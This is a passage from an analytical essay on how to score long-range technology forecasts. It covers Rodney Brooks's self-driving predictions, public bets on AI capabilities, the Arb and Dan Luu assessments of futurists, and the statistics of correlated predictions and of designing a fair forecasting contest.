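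He objects that people help the cars remotely. In an unclear situation, a Waymo can request help from an employee, who might tell it to go around a stationary truck. He cites reports that this happens every one or two miles. Such help adds to the cost of a service that was supposed to save money by not paying drivers, and it can fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked the streets.

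Still, the helpers give advice and do not steer or brake. In a 2019 comment, Brooks defined "truly driverless" as having no human driver in the vehicle or operating it remotely, and Waymo's cars arguably meet that definition. His original prediction did not rule out remote advice either. It seems fairer to say that he was wrong by about eight years.

Brooks has since agreed to count taxi services that use remote helpers in another prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This makes the prediction easier to disprove. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks thinks it cannot go from ten to 50 in one year. Even if the number of cities kept doubling every year, Waymo would not reach 50 until the spring of 2029, so the prediction will probably hold. But if services with remote helpers count here,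 they should also count in the 2032 prediction.

Brooks was also wrong about how driverless cars would spread. In a 2018 Econlib interview, *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that cities would set aside special areas for them with different laws. His predictions about reserved motorway lanes and parking garages without people concern steps in that process. Those predictions held because companies put their cars on ordinary streets instead, so they are poor evidence that he understood how quickly the technology would improve.

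### What the companies promised

For years Brooks has republished a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks says none has come true, even late. The table lists some company forecasts alongside his own. The Tesla forecast is from 2019, so it is not one of the 20.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
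| Tesla | One million driverless taxis | 2020 | None by January 2023 |
| Ford | Driverless technology on the market | 2021 | Closed its joint venture with Volkswagen in 2022 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Not achieved |
| Brooks | Taxis with fixed stops in one major city | 2022 or later | A small night-time service in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Brooks | Taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 or later | Waymo in San Francisco in 2024, with remote helpers |
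| Brooks | Taxis in 50 large cities | 2028 or later | Five cities in 2025 |

(Later scorecards give 2021 for the service with fixed stops, but the outcome is the same with either date.)

Brooks was much closer than the companies on how widely people would use driverless cars. By Brooks's count, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted for 11 years in a row that full self-driving would arrive the next year. But Brooks did worse than Ford at predicting when a large city would have driverless taxis that work roughly like Uber. Ford's date of 2021 was about three years too early, although Ford never ran such a service itself, and Brooks's date was at least eight years too late.

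Other sceptics declared victory too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called sceptics "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The main company affected, General Motors' Cruise, closed that December, but by then Brooks was seeing Waymo's empty cars everywhere on his drive to work.

The choice of predictions also favours Brooks. He wrote many of them in response to claims he considered exaggerated, so they mostly test him on subjects where other people had promised too much. They cannot show how often he would underestimate a technology that was not being hyped. For example, his list includes no forecast for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 37 percent a year. Brooks says this growth surprised him.

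### Three bets about what machines can do

A bet is settled at a single deadline, which the sceptic has to commit to and the optimist cannot keep postponing.

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with people and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Each man put up $10,000, and the winner's chosen charity will receive the money. Kapor argued that judges would be able to identify a machine because it would lack a body and a human life. Kurzweil based his prediction on his law of accelerating returns.

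Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the people.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much shorter version. Participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to act like a particular kind of person, participants identified it as the person 73 percent of the time.

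This result does not settle the bet. The bet's interviews last 24 times as long, so a judge has far more chances to notice a mistake or return to something said an hour earlier. The computer must also compare well with three people instead of one. Kurzweil looks much more likely to win than he did in 2002, but a machine must still pass under the agreed rules before the deadline.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by 30 January 2029. GPT-4 came out in March and got an A on the same exam. Caplan had discussed the answers online, so he tried a new exam, and GPT-4 got an A on that too. The bet requires five As, but Caplan now seems very unlikely to win.

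At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, the critic of METR's 50 percent standard, bet Miles Brundage that AI systems would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks they had listed by the end of 2027. Brundage had correctly backed AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol and later worked at OpenAI. The loser will give money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does.

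Some of these tasks are practical, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Even if AI systems can do the other seven, Brundage needs one of these three to win. The bet has more than a year to run, and the result may depend on the judges' taste.

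### What bets select for

People bet only when both sides like the terms, so bets tend to attract those who disagree strongly. A sceptic who puts the chance of an event at 40 percent and an optimist who puts it at 60 percent have little reason to negotiate rules and find judges. David Levy's chess bet, for example, began as an argument between people who were sure of themselves.

The odds limit what can be inferred from a bet about either person. At even odds, Caplan needed only to think that he was more likely to win than lose. Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he is at least 91 percent confident of winning. Marcus could think that AI would probably manage eight of the tasks and still find the bet attractive. If Brundage loses, that will show he was overconfident, but not necessarily that Marcus was right about AI. The stakes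 are also small for well-known people, who may value the publicity more than the money.

People also tend to bet on questions that a judge can answer, such as whether a program passed an exam. All three of these bets are about what a machine can do, not how many people will use it or whose job it will change. Brooks's best predictions were about how slowly people and businesses would adopt new machines, so the optimists could win every bet without disproving that part of his case.

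## Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

The parties to a bet agree in advance on the question, the deadline and the judges. Most long-range forecasts lack at least one of these, so people can disagree about how good a forecaster was even in hindsight. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky judged in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that three mid-twentieth-century writers had predicted the future reasonably well. Dan Luu, whose literal reading of Kurzweil's predictions gave a score of 7 percent, graded other well-known futurists the same year and found none who scored above 10 percent.

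Karnofsky and Luu were both thinking about AI. Karnofsky believes that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he was answering the economist Tyler Cowen's question about how well past thinkers predicted the future. Luu wanted to find out which prediction methods are trustworthy.

### Arb's writers and Luu's futurists

Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Arb excluded the fiction and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. In about eight weeks it extracted hundreds of predictions and marked each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss).

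Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the claim was already generally known, and a 2 meant experts agreed on it. A 3 was speculative but in line with a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 had no trend behind it. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, excluding ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
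|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky found Clarke harder to judge but solid, and Heinlein bad. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) reports Arb's own verdict that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

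Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking them himself. Six of the 14 people on it had made few predictions he could find or use. Most of the other eight had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score, and only three received a percentage: Kurzweil with 7, the physicist Michio Kaku with 3 and the business writer Patrick Dixon with 10. Luu says Kaku's figure would be 6 percent if he gave full credit for one prediction he had marked half right, which implies that the 3 percent rests on half a success in about 17 predictions.

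Several of these futurists extrapolated trends. In 1970 Alvin Toffler listed several that were accelerating, including the top speed of human travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Luu remarks that Toffler often picked trends that were about to stop. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

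Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one big idea to subjects they barely understood. He contrasts them with people who knew their field well, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. But Luu acknowledges that he chose these people from memory because they had done well, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. The contrast therefore makes Luu's explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

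### Where the two verdicts part

Luu counts near misses as wrong, while Karnofsky excludes them. This difference explains little of the gap between their results, since even counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers Arb's combined score only from 44 to 37 percent.

Luu also graded more strictly. Kaku predicted that by 2020 people would talk to their appliances and the appliances would talk back. Luu thought the direction was pretty good but marked the prediction wrong because Kaku implied that this would happen everywhere. Luu also objected that Arb marked as right some passages he would not call predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

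Kurzweil is the only futurist both Karnofsky and Luu assess, so his scores give a rough idea of how much grading matters. Karnofsky relied on Armstrong's volunteers, whose verdicts on the 2019 predictions were 27 percent favourable, excluding undecided ones. Luu's figure was 7 percent. The two lists of predictions differ, but such a large gap for one person suggests that grading explains much of the disagreement. The choice of people to assess probably explains much of the rest, because Luu accepts that Arb's three writers did better than his futurists even after adjusting for near misses.

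Karnofsky and Luu also have different standards for a good score. Karnofsky says there is no clear benchmark, but he considers it impressive to get about half of a set of detailed, non-obvious predictions right. Luu asks whether a reader could have relied on the predictions, and by that standard a score of 44 percent could be disappointing even if it satisfied Karnofsky.

Karnofsky's argument about AI requires only that the three writers' past forecasts did tolerably well. He says they were mostly guessing off the cuff, while people who forecast AI now spend thousands of hours on reports, weigh counterarguments and practise stating probabilities, so the newer forecasts deserve to be taken seriously. Luu replies that the extra work does not help if the crucial number is a guess. He points out that Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 to 88 percent, depending on how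 much cheaper computation becomes after 2025.

Luu is right that a weak input can go unnoticed in a long report, although the worst input in Cotra's turned out to be algorithmic progress. Karnofsky's argument also has a gap, because an average over hundreds of claims about telephones, rockets and Mars probes is a poor guide to the chance that one much more dramatic claim is true.

### Whom to score

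Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. About 11 of them will get nine or ten right, and if those 11 become famous for it, a later study of famous forecasters will find that they were remarkably accurate. A list of people famous as futurists could be biased the other way, because bold claims attract attention whether or not they come true.

Karnofsky's choice mostly avoids both problems. He remembered the phrase "Big Three", searched for it and took the names that came up, though he glanced at some of their predictions to check that they were relevant. People are strongly tempted to choose forecasters by how they expect them to score. When researchers asked forum readers in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one answered that he could say Gary Marcus, but only because he disagreed with Marcus and thought Marcus would look bad.

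A hit rate also leaves out whatever a forecaster failed to predict. Scientific American notes that Asimov did not foresee the internet, but this does not lower his score from Arb, which covers only the predictions he made.

### What counts as one prediction

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that old ones are hard to learn much from. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, experts predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess program or something far more capable.

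Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when the claims are clear, a scorer has to decide how to divide them into separate predictions. Kurzweil's 1999 book contained 108 predictions for 2009 by his first count, 147 by his second and 172 by Armstrong's. Suppose a forecaster has ten ideas, five of which prove right, and describes four consequences of each that prove right or wrong along with it. A friendly scorer who counts the consequences of the successful ideas separately, but each failed idea once, finds 20 right and five wrong, or 80 percent. A hostile scorer who does the reverse gets 20 percent, even if both judge every outcome correctly.

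Identifying the predictions in a text is difficult even with software. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, asked two language models to extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found between six and 17 on different runs, even with its settings fixed to make its answers as repeatable as possible. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found between 12 and 17.

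### How much information a long list contains

Splitting a forecast into more statements makes its score look more precise without adding much information, because related statements tend to be true or false together. All five statements that Armstrong's assessors unanimously called false concerned virtual reality. If glasses that project convincing virtual worlds are not in general use, predictions that people would use them for phone calls, medical examinations or sex are also false.

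The size of this effect depends on the correlation between outcomes. Suppose a forecaster makes n predictions, each outcome has variance σ², and every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent predictions it would be σ²/n. The correlated list therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent predictions, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

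n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The table applies this to Armstrong's 105 statements about 2019.

| Correlation between outcomes (ρ) | Effective number of predictions | Upper limit, however long the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | None |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between statements is ρ = 0.2, the 105 statements carry about as much information as five independent ones. As the list grows, this effective number (n_eff) approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is five here, so another thousand statements about the same technologies would add little information.

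Suppose 24 percent of such a list came true. If the list held 105 independent predictions, an estimate of the forecaster's general ability would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If it held the equivalent of 4.8, the margin would be about 38 points, so the forecaster might have almost no ability to predict such things or might usually be right. This uncertainty is about how the same person would do on other questions and doesn't affect the count of what came true in 2019.

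Nobody has measured the correlation for Kurzweil's predictions, and 0.2 is only an illustration. A scorer cannot estimate it from one list with one set of outcomes, because if most of the predictions failed, the reason might be a single mistaken assumption or dozens of separate ones. Telling these apart would require similar lists from many periods.

### How far graders agree

Armstrong's 34 assessors rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97 across statements. It would be 0 if they all agreed, about 1.4 if their ratings were spread evenly over the five grades, and 2 if half chose 1 and half chose 5. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", with a standard deviation of 1.7. The assessors may have had different countries in mind, or different ideas of what "rarely" means.

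Averaging helps if there are enough graders. The 2019 statements received about 29 ratings each, so with a typical spread the average is uncertain by about 0.2 of a grade. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine of the 18 volunteers graded the 2009 statements. Luu calculates that the eight besides Armstrong made 506 judgements, or about three per statement. If they disagreed as much as the later group, each average is uncertain by almost 0.6 of a grade, enough to make it hard to tell "weakly true" from "cannot decide".

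Spicer also had a language model score the predictions it had extracted. It matched ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did. Two graders who assigned Arb's mix of scores at random would agree on about four in ten, so the model did better than chance, but ten predictions are too few to say by how much. The comparison was also not independent, because the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's at first and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring them closer. Adjusting the instructions is a sensible way to copy Arb's standard, but the resulting agreement can't show whether that standard is right.

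Arb offered $5 for every entry in its data that a reader persuaded it to correct. Simple mistakes in such data can go uncorrected for years. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts and non-experts gave similar dates for human-level AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to an error in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. Their analysis is therefore no longer evidence that the two groups give similar dates.

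### Difficulty and hindsight

The easiest way to get a high score is to predict things that are almost certain. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told assessors to ignore how trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. This simplifies grading, but the total then measures both foresight and caution. Caplan, who bet against an AI getting As on his exams, reported winning all 23 of his settled bets by 2022. Luu attributes this record mostly to Caplan's habit of taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Caplan was also lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and won by a month.

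Once the outcome is known, it is hard to judge how difficult a prediction was. Armstrong's assessors gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. It sounds trivial now, but Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. A poll of expectations taken in 1999 would have shown how difficult the prediction was at the time.

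Arb's difficulty ratings were a reasonable attempt to deal with this problem. Predictions rated 4 or 5 should fail more often than easier ones, and Heinlein's did, with only one of 17 right. But Asimov and Clarke together got 24 of 45 difficult predictions right (53 percent), compared with 128 of 284 easier ones (45 percent). The difference could easily be chance, or the two writers may have made their boldest claims about the subjects they knew best. Correct predictions may also look more prescient to someone who knows they came true.

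The ratings can also affect conclusions about individuals. Asimov's best result, 83 percent, is for dated, difficult predictions about technology alone, but it is based on only five right and one wrong, with four more ambiguous. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky had singled out this prediction as impressive, but Arb later lowered its difficulty rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

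A difficulty score of 3 means that a claim followed an existing trend, so comparing extrapolators with their critics only on difficult predictions would exclude most cases in which someone extended a trend and was right. But a critic who expected the trend to break would have thought the same prediction very difficult.

Muehlhauser would prefer to compare old forecasts with a simple method applied to the same questions at the time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight extrapolation, but such comparisons rarely exist. He also finds the random-guess baseline in Mullins's study unconvincing.

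### Missing probabilities and flexible dates

Kahn and Wiener at least said roughly how confident they were, but most old forecasts give no probability. Some use words like "possibly" or "likely", but people mean very different things by them. Asking the forecaster afterwards would not help much, because by then both the forecaster and the scorer know what happened.

Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the three writers had been. He distinguishes making interesting predictions that have a fair chance of coming true from knowing how likely they are. On this view, Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent was respectable, but they presented their predictions with far too much confidence. The distinction is fair, but a reader in 1967 had only their stated confidence to go by and would have been badly misled.

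Dates are another source of disagreement. Armstrong told his assessors to rate a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" as true or weakly true. Most of the predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This made them possible to score, but a prediction could then be marked wrong for missing a deadline its writer had never set.

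Some predictions also cannot be proved wrong before their deadline. Suppose an optimist makes ten predictions for 2050 and three have come true by 2026. Counting only settled predictions gives a score of three out of three, while counting the open ones as failures gives three out of ten. The bias is reversed for a sceptic who says that something will not happen before 2050, because that claim can be proved wrong early but not right. Brooks partly avoided this problem by grading some of his predictions before they were due, but those grades depend on his own judgement.

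Claims without a deadline are even harder to score. Heinlein received credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel, though it is hard to imagine when that prediction would have become risky. Luu's survey gave no score to many statements that something "may" happen, because they would be true whatever happened.

### Feasibility and dates

Muehlhauser gave his impression in an earlier essay, *Futurism's Track Record*, that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists are much better at predicting this, he wrote, but they often expect advances too soon, and they are as bad as everyone else at predicting how a technology will change society or which products people will buy.

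His evidence came from tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention and accounts of what educated people used to believe. He called the result an impression and said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive. Books about invention mostly record things that somebody invented, so readers come across doubters who were wrong about aeroplanes more often than doubters who were right about some forgotten machine.

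The comparison also favours futurists because a claim that something is possible can be proved right at any time, but can't clearly be proved wrong unless it breaks a law of physics. Muehlhauser set aside predictions that grossly violated those laws. For technologies that nobody had yet shown to be possible or impossible, he looked at which way informed opinion was moving. More educated people thought human-level AI was possible in 1980 than in 1955, and still more did when he wrote, so he treated the question as moving against Dreyfus. This may have been a good guess about AI, but it relies on the opinions of the same sort of people whose judgement he had just called poor.

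Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so its data allow a partial check of what he wrote about social and commercial consequences.

| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
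| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on technology predictions alone, which fits Muehlhauser's impression. The size of the difference is uncertain because the table excludes ambiguous cases and the predictions are not independent. The table also can't show whether futurists predict better than ordinary educated people, because Arb had no predictions from such people for comparison.

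Other readers of old predictions have reached different conclusions. *Technological predictions*, a blog post about forecasts from 1903 to 1970, says that most of those made before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except in communications. Some of the failed predictions were of products that nobody wanted, such as sawdust cookies, which would fit Muehlhauser's view. But the post also says scientists underestimated how hard the engineering would be.

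The claim that futurists set their dates too early has more support. Simon and Newell were 30 years early about chess, and most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had not come true by then. Scientific American drew the same lesson from Asimov's 1964 predictions, and blamed several of the delays, such as the one in building large desert solar power stations, on a lack of will rather than a lack of technology.

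The usual way of scoring exaggerates how often forecasts are too early. If a forecaster says that something will happen by 2000 and it happens in 1985, the prediction counts as correct, although the expected date may have been 15 years too late. If it happens in 2015, the prediction counts as a miss, so all the misses are dates that were too early. Mullins avoided this by also counting an event as a miss if it came much too soon. When people forecast a specific date or score for Go and AI benchmarks, many expected progress to be slower than it was. Muehlhauser's impression that forecasts tend to be too early is probably right about the futurists he read, but it is not a safe rule for correcting everyone's dates.

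### A fair comparison

To compare extrapolators with critics fairly, researchers would have to recruit both before the outcome was known and ask them the same questions. They would also need to record why each person trusted or distrusted the trend, so that they could group people by those views rather than by occupation or age.

Participants in a forecasting contest could predict the price of computing 20 years from now by giving a probability for each of several price ranges. The ranges would cover every possibility, so a forecast could be wrong in either direction. For comparison, the organisers would calculate a trend forecast with error bands from past prices, using a method like Farmer and Lafond's, and a no-change forecast. Separate questions would cover whether machines could do a named task and how many people used them for it. The rules would specify which source decides the answer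 and what happens if that source disappears. Outside graders who did not know who had made each forecast would settle doubtful cases. The organisers would publish every forecast, and someone with no stake in the result would choose the questions.

The contest would also need enough questions. Suppose the extrapolator gives every event 70 percent, the critic gives every event 30 percent, and the extrapolator's probabilities are correct. On each question, the extrapolator's Brier score is 0.40 better if the event happens and 0.40 worse if it does not. The average advantage is

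0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16,

with a standard deviation of 0.37. For the expected advantage to be twice its standard error, the contest needs (2 × 0.37 / 0.16)², or about 21 independent questions. If the two sides are closer together, at 60 and 40 percent, it needs about 96.

Forecasts are much harder to score when the questions are correlated. With a correlation of 0.02 between questions, a contest needs about 36 questions to provide as much information as 21 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, no number of questions is enough, because together they can never provide more information than 20 independent ones. The organisers would have to spread their questions over unrelated technologies or repeat the contest in different periods. A contest about AI alone, held over a few years, might mostly test whether progress was fast or slow in those years.

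Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies may come closest to what is needed. In the earlier of his two projects, experts gave probabilities for political and economic outcomes up to 25 years ahead. The answers to each question covered all possibilities, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guesser would be right a known share of the time, here one in three. When Tetlock published his main results in 2005, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years, because few of the longer forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in those results fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, although people often cite them to show that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. The last forecasts come due in 2026, but they are about world politics, not technology.

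For AI, the closest thing to a direct comparison of trend extrapolators with their critics is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included two simple baselines. But it did not group participants by their view of extrapolation, and only the questions with short deadlines have answers so far. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet runs for 27 years, but it covers only one question.

None of these studies combines long horizons, many questions about technology, and two opposing groups of forecasters chosen for their views on trends. Muehlhauser's employer planned to keep recording probabilities for its own long-range forecasts so that it might eventually learn how accurate they were. A 20-year contest started now would not produce final results until 2046.
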